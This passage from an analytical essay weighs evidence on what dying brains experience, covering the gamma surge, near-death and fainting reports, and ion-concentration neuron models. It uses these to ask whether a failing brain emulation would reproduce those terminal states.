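Charpier describes recordings from inside single cortical neurons of suffocating rats. During the surge, the neurons fired in rhythm and their voltage repeatedly rose and fell. Each rise consisted of small ripples at 100 to 140 Hz, shaped like ordinary synaptic signals, so the neurons were receiving a lot of transmitter.

Slices of cortex kept alive in a dish show the same barrage. In the first minute without oxygen, neurons receive excitatory and inhibitory signals at rates of up to 300 a second. Normally a spike travels down a neuron's axon and lets calcium into the terminal, and the calcium causes the release of transmitter. But the barrage continues after researchers add tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks spikes, so oxygen loss must act on release more directly. The likely sequence, which Charpier calls not fully understood, is this:

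1. Glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, builds up outside the cells.
2. It activates receptors, and calcium rises inside the cells.
3. The calcium makes terminals release more transmitter, both excitatory and inhibitory.
4. The combined signals push the neurons' voltage up and down, and they fire together.

The neurons' average voltage stays close to normal during the surge, unlike in the depolarization wave, so their pumps must still be working. The surge is odd because gamma rhythms use nearly as much energy as epileptic activity, and the brain has just lost its supply. Charpier therefore suspects that some mechanism besides failing metabolism contributes.

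This account can explain fast activity without assuming that the brain is perceiving or remembering anything. Even crayfish neurons fire faster for a few minutes when researchers deprive them of oxygen or poison them with cyanide. The account less easily explains why distant regions would synchronise. Vicente and colleagues suggest that a briefly over-excitable network produces whatever patterns its wiring favours. A dying brain could then resemble a waking one because the same connections shape activity in both. This leaves open whether such a pattern would come with experience, since the brain also produces dreams without help from the senses.

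### Gamma activity as a marker of consciousness

How strongly gamma activity indicates consciousness depends on how often it appears without consciousness, as well as how often conscious people show it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conscious brains show strong gamma activity 90 percent of the time and unconscious ones 50 percent of the time. An observer who gave a patient an even chance of being conscious should raise that to only about 64 percent after seeing strong gamma activity.

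Gamma activity clearly does occur in unconscious brains. Shlobin and colleagues cite examples from slow-wave sleep and anaesthesia, along with studies in which experience changed while gamma activity didn't. They think gamma activity may reflect the consequences of conscious processing more than consciousness itself, though they accept that it plays a part in perception. Vicente co-wrote their review, so the criticism doesn't come only from rival researchers.

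Shaw points out that in Borjigin's rats, absolute gamma power differed little between wakefulness and anaesthesia in any of the four gamma sub-bands. I'd give this less weight than Shaw does, because the anaesthetic included ketamine, and there is evidence that ketamine raises gamma power and can produce vivid experiences. Rats anaesthetised this way are therefore a poor stand-in for an animal that feels nothing. The rats' surge also exceeded their waking activity in coherence, which power doesn't measure.

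Koch's doubts carry weight because he has long favoured the idea that gamma activity and the posterior hot zone are central to consciousness. He answers "Perhaps" to the suggestion that the two Michigan patients woke from their comas and experienced something. He worries more about seizures. A brain without oxygen releases large amounts of transmitter and loses its balance between excitation and inhibition, which he considers ideal conditions for groups of neurons to synchronise abnormally. The barrage that Charpier describes fits this well. Xu and colleagues found no seizures in the scalp recordings, but they accept that their electrodes could have missed small or deep ones.

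If the surge is a seizure, the dying person may or may not feel it. Generalised seizures usually abolish awareness, but people with epilepsy can also hallucinate or feel that they have left their bodies. Surgeons have reliably induced that out-of-body feeling by stimulating the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes. Xu and colleagues saw raised gamma connectivity at this junction on both sides of the brain, and propose it as a possible EEG signature of out-of-body experiences. Whether the person felt anything would depend largely on how far the abnormal activity spread and whether the rest of the cortex was still working.

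Muscle activity is the other obvious possible explanation, because tense muscles in the scalp, jaw and neck produce fast electrical signals. Shaw cites an experiment in which paralysing two volunteers reduced the gamma-range power of their scalp signals 10- to 200-fold. A dying patient whose muscles tightened could therefore show a large rise in apparent brain activity with no change in the brain.

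Xu and colleagues checked for muscle signals by separating the EEG mathematically into its component sources. They found no muscle component in the younger woman's surge, although movement during removal of her breathing tube had probably inflated it. In the other patient, muscle signals clustered at two electrodes, on the left and right near the front of the head. Removing those signals reduced the surge but didn't eliminate it, and coupling and coherence barely changed. Gamma power rose most steeply at those two electrodes, and some parts of the patients' brains had almost no activity at baseline, so the 391-fold figure probably overstates the surge.

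Muscle activity is less likely to explain the surge in rats, because some of the suffocated rats were paralysed and still had it. Even Shaw considers muscle an unlikely explanation for the surge as a whole.

None of the patients in these recordings survived to say whether they felt anything. Michigan Medicine's *Evidence of conscious-like activity in the dying brain* quotes one of the researchers as saying that they can't link the signals to an experience in the same patients. The Michigan group presents the findings as a framework for studying hidden consciousness in the dying, and says that larger studies at several hospitals should include patients who have an EEG running during a cardiac arrest and live. In their paper, Xu and colleagues call the activation of the hot zone suggestive of conscious processing, but they also say it could be a by-product or a sign of disease.

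Another objection, from Greyson, Kelly and Dunseath (2013) in *Surge of neurophysiological activity in the dying brain*, is that every rat had the surge but only 10 to 20 percent of cardiac arrest survivors report a near-death experience. Borjigin's team replied that laboratory rats are far more alike than patients are, and that some patients may have an experience and forget it. The reply is reasonable, but if patients can forget the experience, the theory is harder to test, because a survivor who remembers nothing no longer counts against it.

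Koch proposed two tests that don't depend on waiting for survivors. The first, a more direct check for hidden consciousness, is to send a magnetic pulse into an unresponsive patient's cortex and measure how the response spreads. The second is to check whether healthy people have large gamma surges in the hot zone during states that resemble near-death experiences, such as those caused by high doses of psychedelics.

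Shaw argues that the second test counts against the theory, because the drug DMT, which can closely mimic a near-death experience, mainly produces slow waves and weakens the alpha and beta rhythms. But gamma activity didn't drop with the others, and Shaw acknowledges later analyses that found increases in gamma power with DMT, ketamine and phencyclidine. His conclusion that the surge is "highly unlikely" to cause near-death experiences seems too strong for such mixed evidence. The evidence does count against treating gamma power alone as the signature of such states.

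### Shaw's proposal of a source in the amygdala

Shaw suggests, more radically, that the cortex doesn't generate the surge at all. He takes the idea from a 1984 Soviet experiment in which researchers stopped the hearts of dogs under ether and then resuscitated them. About half an hour after resuscitation began, while the cortex was still almost flat, bursts of strong activity appeared in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is involved in fear and other emotions. Weaker copies appeared all over the cortex at the same moments, and they faded or vanished when the researchers destroyed the amygdala.

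Shaw proposes that the cortical electrodes were picking up activity in the amygdala from a distance, and that electrodes on dying rats and people do the same. Signals from a single deep source would reach every electrode at once, which would explain the high coherence.

The comparison is imperfect because the dogs' bursts came during recovery, whereas the rats' surge comes seconds after the heart stops. The bursts were also in the alpha range, far slower than 40 Hz. Shaw attributes the difference in speed to species, resuscitation and above all ether, which slows the amygdala's rhythm. Charpier's account of the recordings inside cortical neurons is a harder problem for Shaw's idea. Those cells received synaptic signals and fired in rhythm with the surge, which they wouldn't do if the cortex were only passively conducting a signal from somewhere else. The amygdala might still drive the cortex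 or add to the recording. Shaw suggests destroying the amygdala in rats to test his idea, which would be refuted if the surge survived.

### Signs of distress

Neither gamma power nor coherence shows whether an experience is pleasant or awful. Even if Shaw were right that the amygdala is involved, its fast bursts alone wouldn't show that the emotion was fear, because fear, pain, stress, learning and noise all evoke them.

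The Michigan patients' response to losing oxygen bears more directly on air hunger. It began in the somatosensory cortices, which handle bodily sensation and, according to Xu and colleagues, receive input from a brainstem centre that controls breathing. Losing the ventilator also increases the drive to breathe and triggers the body's stress response, and the two patients' heart rates rose. Together, these changes would frighten someone awake, but these two had shown no sign of awareness for at least a day, and reflexes that control breathing and the heart can work in people who feel nothing.

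## What dying and fainting feel like

The third premise is that whatever a dying person experiences is distressing. EEG recordings can't show whether this is true, so the evidence has to come from people who lost blood flow to the brain and lived to describe it. Some had a cardiac arrest, and others were healthy people who blacked out in experiments. Most of the experiences they report are neutral or pleasant. The clearest evidence of distress is of the breathlessness, pain and fear that dying people feel while they are still awake.

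### Memories of cardiac arrest

Most people who survive a cardiac arrest remember nothing of it, according to *Lapses of the Heart*, a 2023 study of survivors' reports. The 10 to 20 percent who report a near-death experience describe a vivid memory that may include leaving the body, a bright light, scenes from the past or a feeling of great peace.

Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness during Resuscitation II*, usually called AWARE II, tried to study these memories closer to their source. They brought brain monitors and hidden test images to resuscitations in hospitals. The study covered 567 cardiac arrests. Fifty-three patients survived, 28 of them gave interviews, and 11 of the 28 (39.3 percent) reported memories or perceptions that suggested consciousness. The researchers sorted these into four categories:

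| Category | People, out of 28 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coming out of coma during CPR | 2 | 7.1% |
| Coming out of coma after resuscitation | 2 | 7.1% |
| Dream-like experience | 3 | 10.7% |
| Transcendent "recalled experience of death" | 6 | 21.4% |

The category counts add up to 13, so at least one person is in more than one category. With so few interviews, the 39.3 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 58 percent. Four of the 13 entries are about waking during or after CPR, when at least some blood was reaching the brain, so they are poor evidence of what a brain does without blood flow. None of the 28 identified the hidden images, so the result doesn't support the idea that survivors really see the room from outside their bodies.

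The first AWARE study, of 2,060 arrests, also produced a figure of 39 percent, but it refers to something weaker, survivors who felt they had been aware but couldn't recall any events. According to *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, a 2025 study that summarises the earlier work, 9 percent had something like a near-death experience and 2 percent explicitly remembered sights and sounds from the arrest.

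AWARE II's four categories don't separate pleasant experiences from distressing ones. According to *Neuro-functional modeling of near-death experiences in contexts of altered states of consciousness* (Romand and Ehret, 2023), a "recalled experience of death" must have positive, transformative effects on the person's life and must not resemble delirium, delusions or ordinary dreams. A terrifying experience that left someone worse off therefore wouldn't qualify. The AWARE II researchers also collected accounts from 126 survivors outside the hospital study and found delusions among them. Some people had mistaken the pain of CPR for torture or a scene in hell.

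### Distressing near-death experiences

Romand and Ehret describe the great majority of near-death experiences as positive or neutral. In 2019 Cassol and colleagues found that 17 of 123 near-death reports (14 percent) were distressing. In 1992 Bruce Greyson and Nancy Evans Bush distinguished three kinds of distressing near-death experience: a typical one that the person finds frightening, a feeling of being utterly alone or of not existing, and a hellish scene with judgment or torment.

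Greyson and Bush studied only distressing accounts, so their work can't show how common distressing experiences are. Cassol and colleagues studied only people who reported a near-death experience, so their 14 percent figure leaves out everyone who remembered nothing. If 10 to 20 percent of survivors have a near-death experience and 14 percent of those are distressing, then roughly 1 to 3 survivors in 100 have a distressing one. This estimate is crude because the two figures come from different groups.

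The reported share of frightening near-death experiences is probably too low, because the standard questionnaire favours pleasant ones. The Greyson scale, which Shlobin and colleagues reproduce, has 16 items worth up to 2 points each, and a total of 7 or more counts as a near-death experience. Three items are about peace, joy and harmony with the universe, so someone who felt blissful can score 6 points from those alone. No item is about fear. Someone who felt terrified has to reach 7 through other items, such as a change in the speed of time or a sense of leaving the body, and is more likely to fall short. People may also be less willing to tell an interviewer about a frightening experience, such as going to hell, than a pleasant one.

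Many survivors have psychological problems afterwards. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* gives ranges of 13 to 41 percent for anxiety, 15 to 45 percent for depression and 20 to 50 percent for post-traumatic stress disorder. These figures don't measure how often people have terrible experiences during the arrest. Most survivors remember nothing of it, and they have other reasons to be anxious, including the fact that their heart has already stopped once.

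### Who reports, and when the memory formed

Researchers can interview very few of the people whose hearts stop. AWARE II interviewed 28 people from 567 cardiac arrests, about 5 percent, and all 28 had brains that recovered. Someone whose brain goes through the whole sequence and never recovers might experience something quite different, and nobody can tell whether it would be better or worse.

It's also hard to tell when a survivor's memory formed. It could date from the seconds before the EEG went flat, from CPR, from the cortex's recovery, or from confused days in intensive care. Researchers have usually collected near-death reports long after the event, sometimes several years later.

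Romand and Ehret think near-death experiences probably form during recovery. They rely partly on centrifuge tests in which strong acceleration drained blood from fighter pilots' heads until they blacked out. Researchers recorded nearly 1,000 blackouts over 16 years, and the pilots were unconscious for 12 seconds on average. A pilot's last memory generally came from before the blackout, and memory started working again before full consciousness returned. Some pilots had short dreams that included their own limbs jerking. The jerking starts after people lose consciousness, so those dreams can't have come from before the blackout. Recordings from rats deprived of oxygen and then revived led other researchers to a similar view.

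So no survivor's report can be matched to the gamma surge. If the memories form during recovery, the pleasant majority of reports and the hellish minority are both weak evidence of what losing consciousness for the last time feels like. Someone could also suffer for several seconds and forget it.

### Fainting in the laboratory

Studies of fainting avoid some of these problems, because researchers can watch the whole event and ask about it straight away. For *Syncope*, Lempert, Bauer and Schmidt (1994) recruited 59 healthy volunteers, all students in their twenties, to make themselves faint. Each student breathed hard for 20 seconds while squatting, stood up quickly and then strained against a closed throat for 10 seconds. This rapidly lowers blood flow to the brain, and the effect ends once the person is lying down. Two cameras filmed the students as they fell onto a foam mat, and the researchers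 interviewed them as soon as they came round.

Forty-two students fainted completely, for an average of 12 seconds. Sixty percent of them had hallucinations. Some saw only a grey haze, coloured patches or bright lights, while others saw familiar places and people. Four felt that they had left their bodies. More than a third also heard things, such as roaring or unintelligible voices. Seven students called the experience negative because they had felt helpless and disoriented, and the rest were neutral or positive about it. Students commonly described feeling weightless, detached and at peace.

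The students looked much worse than they felt. Ninety percent of those who fainted had muscle jerks, 40 percent moaned, and about three-quarters had their eyes open. A bystander would probably have thought many of them were suffering. The same signs in a dying person are therefore poor evidence of distress. The students' testimony has a gap, though, because Lempert and colleagues counted a faint as complete only if the student couldn't remember the fall.

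The researchers later repeated the procedure with an EEG and got six usable recordings. Large slow waves appeared as the students lost consciousness, and in three of the six the EEG then went flat for a few seconds. Muscle activity obscured the recordings while the students were breathing hard and straining, so nobody can tell whether the students had anything like a gamma surge.

Lempert and colleagues found the hallucinations strikingly similar to near-death experiences. They suggest that both occur when lack of oxygen suppresses the neocortex, so that it no longer restrains the limbic structures, the parts of the brain most involved in emotion and memory. If so, a faint is a reasonable model for the first few seconds of a cardiac arrest.

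Induced fainting is a gentler model of dying in at least two ways. The students knew they would wake up. They had also breathed out a lot of carbon dioxide, and a build-up of carbon dioxide is the main reason people feel desperate for air. Carbon dioxide does build up in someone who is suffocating, so the students' peaceful reports don't apply to the period before a suffocating person passes out.

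### The neck-cuff experiments

The 1943 experiments that timed how quickly people collapse without blood flow to the brain also gave some evidence of how this feels. Pilots were blacking out in steep dives in the early 1940s, and Ralph Rossen, Herman Kabat and John Anderson, in Red Wing, Minnesota, wanted to know how to prevent blackouts or speed up recovery. They stopped the blood flow with an inflatable collar around the lower neck, which reached a pressure of 600 millimetres of mercury in an eighth of a second.

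According to *Acute Arrest of Cerebral Circulation in Man Revisited* (Smith, 2019), the researchers first tested themselves and their associates, seven people in all. They then tested 66 men at the state prison in Stillwater, 54 at a reformatory in St. Cloud, and patients at a state hospital. Smith defends the study, stressing that the prisoners were informed volunteers and that some wrote letters offering to help the war effort again. But a prisoner may not feel free to refuse, and a psychiatric inpatient may feel even less free. *Statistical Analysis of the Human Strangulation Experiments* (Forster and Whinnery, 1992), a reanalysis for the US Navy, counts 126 healthy men and 11 patients with schizophrenia. The original researchers stopped circulation for longest in the patients, for up to 100 seconds.

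In the few seconds before the healthy men lost consciousness, their vision blurred or narrowed, or they saw streaks and twinkling lights. About half felt numbness, tingling or shooting pains. One had a pain like an electric shock and let go of the switch that kept the collar inflated, which ended the test. Just before blacking out, some men could still see but couldn't move their eyes, and some knew what was happening but couldn't move at all. That helplessness lasted about a second and is the most plausible source of fear in losing consciousness itself.

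Afterwards some of the men were confused or apathetic and some were euphoric, with a foolish smile. Others denied that they had blacked out.

One man at St. Cloud had a much worse time on his third test. He wrote that "everything went pitch-black when I felt the jolt", and compared it to being knocked out in a fight. He had a seizure, then came round and fainted again three times. Within an hour he seemed well, apart from a headache and shakiness that wore off by early afternoon. His first two blackouts had been nothing like this, so the same method can produce quite different experiences even in the same person.

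Smith reports 341 tests on 129 men with no lasting harm. The team was measuring times and reflexes, so these descriptions are anecdotes and don't give a rate like Lempert's 17 percent. They do suggest that a very fast loss of blood flow leaves a person only a few seconds to feel anything unpleasant.

### Breathlessness, pain and fear

Most dying people have much longer than that. *Perspectives, attitudes and experiences of introducing noninvasive medical technologies in end-of-life care* (Hov, Førde and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of dying nursing-home patients. Among those who could still communicate, over half were short of breath, nearly half were in pain and nearly a third were anxious. These rates are several times higher than the share of near-death experiences that people describe as distressing.

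In these patients the suffering starts in the body. Fluid in the lungs or a tumour pressing on a nerve sends signals to a cortex that still has enough oxygen to turn them into experience. The failing cortex need not produce any distress itself, and once it stops working, the body's signals can no longer cause distress.

It is hard to know when that happens. Many patients become unresponsive in their last days, and Hov and colleagues warn that some may still be conscious and in pain but unable to tell anyone. Sedatives can also leave a patient unable to complain. Researchers are planning to monitor dying patients with EEG to look for hidden consciousness. But when Hov and colleagues screened 3,288 articles for studies of how patients, families and staff feel about such monitoring, they found none.

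Being close to death isn't always unpleasant, even for people who are awake. *The dying-moment dream hypothesis* includes an estimate that 50 to 60 percent of conscious dying patients have dreams or visions in their last days or weeks. These often feature dead relatives, and most patients find them comforting.

Resuscitation can add distress that the dying process wouldn't have caused. Chest compressions sometimes push enough blood to the brain to wake the patient while the heart is still stopped. *CPR-Induced Consciousness during Ventricular Fibrillation*, a 2024 review of such cases, includes a 57-year-old man who flailed and pulled at his ventilation mask until staff restrained, sedated and paralysed him. A 64-year-old woman told the team she wanted them to stop. A 62-year-old man reached for his breathing tube, but left it alone and gave a thumbs up once the staff explained what they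 were doing. All three died, so no study of survivors could have included them.

The third premise therefore looks much stronger for the run-up to unconsciousness than for the shutdown of the cortex. A brain that stopped abruptly would miss most of the run-up. An emulation would go through it only if its simulated body sent the same signals for long enough before the stop.

### The dying-moment dream hypothesis

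There is one recent theory in which the failing cortex itself can produce terror. In *The dying-moment dream hypothesis*, a paper published in March 2026, the psychologist Recai Kayış proposes that the brain creates a final dream as it dies, and that stories of heaven and hell reflect such dreams. The proposal has four steps:

1. Lack of oxygen disables the neurons that hold others back. Fast activity breaks out towards the back of the cortex, and since the senses no longer provide any input, the brain builds a simulation out of its own contents.
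2. The amygdala favours the memories with the strongest emotions. Guilt, fear or trauma makes the dream frightening, while love and security make it comforting. The person's culture supplies the characters and the scenery.
3. The brain loses track of time, so a few seconds seem boundless.
4. The person never wakes up and discovers that it was a dream, so it remains their last experience.

Kayış collected no new data, and some of the steps have much more support than others. The gamma surge supports the first step, though Kayış accepts that such activity doesn't prove consciousness.

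The second step is mostly conjecture. It draws on sleep research, which has found that emotionally important events tend to reappear in dreams five to seven days later, as the brain moves memories into long-term storage. Kayış assumes that a brain without oxygen could select emotional memories in the same way within seconds, but nobody has observed this. Kayış also calls the dying brain's state "hyper-REM", after the sleep stage with the most vivid dreams, but only as a metaphor. The drug DMT has a minor role in the theory as a possible amplifier of the dream, but there is no evidence that the human brain makes enough of it to cause hallucinations.

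The third step has no direct evidence, because nobody can ask the dying how long their last seconds seemed. The fourth step is true if there is a dream and the person dies during it, so it doesn't support the others.

Kayış's best evidence that people's own minds supply the content of near-death experiences is that reports vary between cultures. Western accounts often include a tunnel and a loving being of light. Japanese accounts rarely have the tunnel and tend to have a river, and Thai accounts feature messengers from the god of death and strict judgment. But culture would also shape a story that a survivor pieced together after waking up, which is the main rival explanation. Kayış rejects that explanation partly because AWARE II detected organised EEG rhythms in some patients as late as 35 to 60 minutes into CPR. Those rhythms show that some brains were active during resuscitation, but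 they don't show when any survivor's memory formed.

Kayış also argues that a severe lack of oxygen normally causes confusion, so it can't explain clear and structured experiences without some further mechanism. Lempert's students are a partial counterexample, because some of them saw realistic scenes or had out-of-body experiences during faints that lasted seconds. None of them is recorded as having had a full life review.

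The theory predicts that people with documented trauma, severe anxiety or unresolved moral conflict have hellish near-death experiences more often than other people. Kayış accepts that finding no such link would count heavily against the theory. But a link could also arise because frightened people have frightening dreams as they recover in intensive care. To favour the final dream over that explanation, researchers would need to show that the memory formed before the brain recovered.

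## When an emulation would reproduce a dying brain

The fourth premise is that an emulation that fails or halts would reproduce the activity of a dying brain. It could reproduce the depolarization wave only if the model includes ion concentrations and the pumps that maintain them, and the simulated energy supply for those pumps fails. A very detailed emulation can leave out the ion concentrations and pumps, and one that includes them might run for years without its simulated energy supply failing. The gamma surge, slow waves and silence that come before the depolarization wave have somewhat different requirements.

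### Why the classical model can't run down

Neuroscientists still describe a nerve cell's voltage with equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Dahlem, Schumacher and Hübel (2014), in *Linking a genetic defect in migraine to spreading depression*, set them out beside newer versions. The classical model is

C × dV/dt = −(INa + IK + Ileak) + Iapp

V is the cell's voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and Iapp is any current that the experimenter injects. The other terms are currents through the membrane's channels. The one for sodium is

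INa = gNa × m³h × (V − ENa)

Here gNa is the conductance with every sodium channel open, and m³h is the fraction open at that moment. The last bracket is the driving force. Sodium flows faster the further V is from ENa, the voltage at which sodium would stop flowing. In the classical model ENa is fixed at +50 millivolts, and the corresponding value for potassium, EK, is fixed at −77 millivolts.

Because those constants never change, the simulated cell can fire a billion spikes without using up any of its sodium or potassium gradient. The equations leave out the pumps, which would have nothing to restore, so a modeller has no parameter for simulating a loss of oxygen. Treating the gradients as fixed is a good approximation in a healthy cell, since one spike moves very few ions. Hübel, Schöll and Dahlem (2013), in *Bistable dynamics underlying excitability of ion homeostasis in neuron models*,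 report that voltage changes about five orders of magnitude faster than ion concentrations in their model.

A classical cell can fall silent in a way that looks a bit like dying. Dahlem and colleagues found that it fires repeatedly under a steady current of about 10 to 155 microamps per square centimetre and stops firing above that range. But its ion gradients remain intact, and it returns to normal when the current ends.

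### Letting the ions move

To make a cell that can run down, modellers first turn the batteries into variables. At every time step the computer puts the latest potassium concentrations inside and outside the cell (Kin and Kout) into the Nernst equation to get the new EK, and does the same for sodium. The currents then have to change the concentrations:

dKin/dt = −c × (IK − 2 × Ipump)
dNain/dt = −c × (INa + 3 × Ipump)

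The constant c converts a current into a change of concentration, and the 2 and 3 are the numbers of ions the pump moves in each cycle. Ions that leave the cell enter the space outside it, which is smaller, so concentrations change faster there.

The pump is the only term that needs energy to push ions back where they came from. Hübel and Dahlem (2014), in *Dynamics from seconds to hours in Hodgkin-Huxley model with time-dependent ion concentrations*, use this form for it, as most of these models do:

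Ipump = ρ / [(1 + e^((25 − Nain)/3)) × (1 + e^(5.5 − Kout))]

The pump speeds up when sodium collects inside the cell or potassium collects outside, up to a maximum rate ρ. Lowering ρ simulates a cut in the energy supply. Many models also let potassium move from the space around the cell into supporting cells called glia and into the blood.

### The 2011 simulation

Zandt, ten Haken and colleagues (2011), in *Neural Dynamics during Anoxia and the "Wave of Death"*, used a model like this to explain a large, slow wave in the EEG of decapitated rats. Another group had recorded the wave while testing whether decapitation was a humane way to kill the animals. The EEG disappeared after 15 to 20 seconds, and the wave came after another half a minute of silence. That group suggested that the wave might be the neurons all dying at once.

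Zandt and colleagues simulated a single neuron and the fluid around it. At rest, the neuron's voltage was −68 millivolts, and the potassium concentration was 139 millimolar inside the cell and 3.8 outside. They then set the pumps, glial uptake and exchange with the blood to zero at the same time and ran the simulation.

Potassium leaked out. The effect on the voltage is easy to check, because a resting cell sits at the average of its batteries, weighted by how easily each ion leaks:

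V = (gNa × ENa + gK × EK + gCl × ECl) / (gNa + gK + gCl)

The model's leak conductances are 0.0175 for sodium and 0.05 each for potassium and chloride, and its starting concentrations give reversal potentials of about +53, −96 and −82 mV. Their average, weighted by conductance, puts the resting voltage at about −68 mV. If the potassium concentration outside the cell doubles to 7.6 mM and nothing else changes much, potassium's reversal potential becomes −77 mV and the resting voltage rises to about −60 mV, which is nearly enough to make the cell fire.

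Zandt and colleagues report that the voltage drifted up by about 0.7 millivolts a second. At 28.7 seconds the cell started firing by itself, at 10 spikes a second. Each spike released more potassium, which raised the voltage and brought the next spike sooner, and within 7 seconds the rate had reached 500 a second. During the last 2 of those seconds, the average voltage rose from −50 to −20 millivolts and the spikes shrank to nothing. The cell's sodium channels had inactivated and couldn't reopen, so the cell fell silent, a condition called depolarization block. The sodium and potassium gradients ran down together over the next minute.

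The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. A drift of 0.7 millivolts a second for 28.7 seconds would bring the cell's membrane potential to −48 millivolts, but Zandt and colleagues put the firing threshold at around −58, so the average drift was probably nearer 0.35 millivolts a second. This discrepancy doesn't affect the rest of the result.

The burst came from the model's ordinary channels once the pumps had stopped, without anyone programming it in, as Sandberg and Bostrom's argument about emergent processes would predict. The sudden collapse also didn't need a sudden cause. In the simulation, the pumps had been off for half a minute before the first spike, whereas earlier researchers had suggested that the depolarization comes when the last of the fuel runs out.

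To compare this with the rat recordings, Zandt and colleagues assumed that many such cells collapse within about 300 milliseconds of each other. They averaged the cells' voltages and applied the filter used on the rat recordings. The result looked like the rats' wave but came earlier, at around 35 seconds instead of 50. They think the difference is due to fuel left in the rats' tissue. They also rejected the idea that the wave marks death.

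### Short failures and incomplete recovery

A partial loss of energy can be enough to cause a collapse. In a related model, Dahlem and colleagues lowered the pumps to 20 percent of their maximum over 10 seconds, held them there, and brought them back over 5 seconds. A hold of 13.6 seconds led to a full collapse, while after shorter holds the cell returned to normal within seconds. When they gave the cell a sodium-channel mutation that causes a rare form of migraine, 7.2 seconds was enough. So an emulation detailed enough to copy a person's ion channels could also copy their vulnerability to a short interruption in energy supply.

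A cell can also stay collapsed after the cause is gone. Hübel and colleagues found that working pumps alone can't restore a collapsed cell, and that something else, such as glia or blood, has to carry away the excess potassium. van Susteren, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of the Glutamate–Glutamine Cycle in Synaptic Transmission During Ischemia*, found something similar in a much more detailed model of a neuron and a glial cell in a simulated oxygen bath. After 55 minutes without oxygen, the neuron stayed depolarized even when the oxygen returned, but it recovered when they blocked its sodium channels for ten minutes.

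An operator who accidentally cut off an emulation's oxygen might therefore turn the oxygen back on and find that parts of the brain were still in depolarization block. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the failure would avoid this.

### Requirements for the surge, the slow waves and the silence

The cell in the 2011 simulation had no synapses, so its burst isn't the gamma surge, which comes earlier, when neurons receive a barrage of signals from one another.

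To produce the surge as Charpier describes it, a model would also need at least excitatory and inhibitory synapses and a rule that makes them release more transmitter when oxygen falls. In most models, a cell releases transmitter only when it spikes, but in brain slices the barrage continues when spikes are blocked, so the modeller would have to add the rule separately. The model by van Susteren and colleagues lacks this rule, though it includes detailed chemistry. In that model, lack of oxygen affects only the pumps and one enzyme that recycles glutamate.

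A surge may also have other causes. Xu and colleagues suggest that lack of oxygen could upset the balance between excitation and inhibition. If so, a network whose inhibitory synapses failed first might produce fast rhythms without any special release rule. Until we know the mechanism in real brains, it will be hard to tell which emulations could have a surge.

Slow waves seem to need a much simpler model, which can do without ion concentrations if it includes energy in some form. Charpier describes a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with one extra term for metabolism. As the supply of ATP falls, the cells begin to fire in synchrony and the rhythm slows into the delta range, as it does in animals without oxygen.

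To reproduce the silence before the wave, a model needs the potassium channels that open when ATP falls, or another mechanism that shuts cells down early. Charpier's other candidates include a build-up of adenosine, which stops synapses from releasing transmitter. *Near-Death High-Frequency Hyper-Synchronization in the Rat Hippocampus* points to potassium channels opened by calcium. The neuron in the 2011 simulation had none of these mechanisms. Its voltage rose from the start instead of falling first, and it was silent for 28.7 seconds only because nothing was stimulating it.

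### A burst that reaches other cells

Zandt and colleagues could justify modelling a single cell because synapses fail early in a brain without oxygen. By the time of the final burst, neurons no longer get input from each other, so each one collapses more or less alone. But pumps and synapses are separate parts of a model, so a builder could easily make the pumps depend on energy and not the synapses. A spike would then add the same amount to a connected cell's voltage however little oxygen was left.

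In such an emulation, the final burst would probably travel along the brain's own wiring. This is an inference that the published simulations don't test. If it's right, the emulation would die differently from its original in two ways.

The emulation might stay conscious longer than a dying person would. People collapse within about 7 seconds of losing blood flow to the brain, largely because their synapses fail. With synapses that never fail, the simulated cortex could keep working while its cells slowly lost potassium. It probably wouldn't last the full 28.7 seconds, since an active neuron loses potassium faster than a resting one, but it could easily last longer than 7.

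The burst would also arrive in a cortex that was still active. The main reason to think that people don't feel the terminal wave is that their cortex has already been silent for some time, which wouldn't be true here. The burst could still go unfelt, since it might resemble a generalised seizure, but there is less reason to think the seconds before it would. A less complete model of dying could therefore be worse for the emulation than an accurate one.

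Inhibition is the best reason to doubt this. *How does Spreading Depression Spread?*, a later review by Zandt, ten Haken and colleagues (2014), discusses depolarization waves in tissue with a good oxygen supply, where the synapses still work. It points out that high potassium also excites inhibitory neurons, so firing may increase less than it does in an isolated cell. Blocking inhibition can set off a depolarization wave, which suggests that inhibition normally gives some protection. Inhibition might also weaken the final burst, or at least delay it.

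The model by van Susteren and colleagues covers half of the mixed case. Its neuron still releases glutamate during the burst that follows the loss of oxygen. The concentration outside the cell rises to as much as 0.01 millimolar, several hundred times its resting level, before failed uptake and leaks raise it to 7.5 millimolar. The model has no receiving neuron, so it doesn't cover how the released glutamate would affect the network. Van Susteren and colleagues also cite experiments in which glutamate rises in two phases, the first due to firing. Real dying neurons may therefore pass on some of their last activity, and a real brain may differ less from the mixed case than it seems to.

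A fairly simple simulation could test this. The 2014 review names a network model by Ullah and colleagues that has excitatory cells, inhibitory cells and changing ion concentrations. A researcher could set its pumps to zero and run it twice from the same starting state, once with the synapses left alone and once with transmitter release falling to zero over the first 10 seconds or so. If the inference is right, the network would stay active for longer in the first run than in the second, and its final burst would be more synchronised. If the two bursts looked the same, or if inhibition kept the burst in the first run small, there would be little to worry about. The network should be active at the start, because a resting network would hide the difference in how long it keeps working.

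### Which models can show which states

| Type of model | What it tracks | Terminal states it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Simple spiking | Voltage, synapse strengths | None; slow waves if the modeller adds an energy term |
| Classical Hodgkin-Huxley | Voltage, channel gates | None, because the ion gradients are fixed |
| Ion-concentration | Voltage, gates, ions, pumps | Final burst and depolarization, if someone turns the pumps down |
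| Full metabolic | All of the above, plus oxygen or ATP | Final burst and depolarization whenever oxygen fails; the surge, slow waves and silence only with the extra mechanisms |

For the depolarization to travel as a wave, a model must also include the diffusion of potassium and glutamate into neighbouring tissue. According to the 2014 review, this is probably the main way the depolarization spreads. If the model treats the fluid around each cell as a separate compartment, the cells will collapse one by one as they run down, with no wave passing between them.

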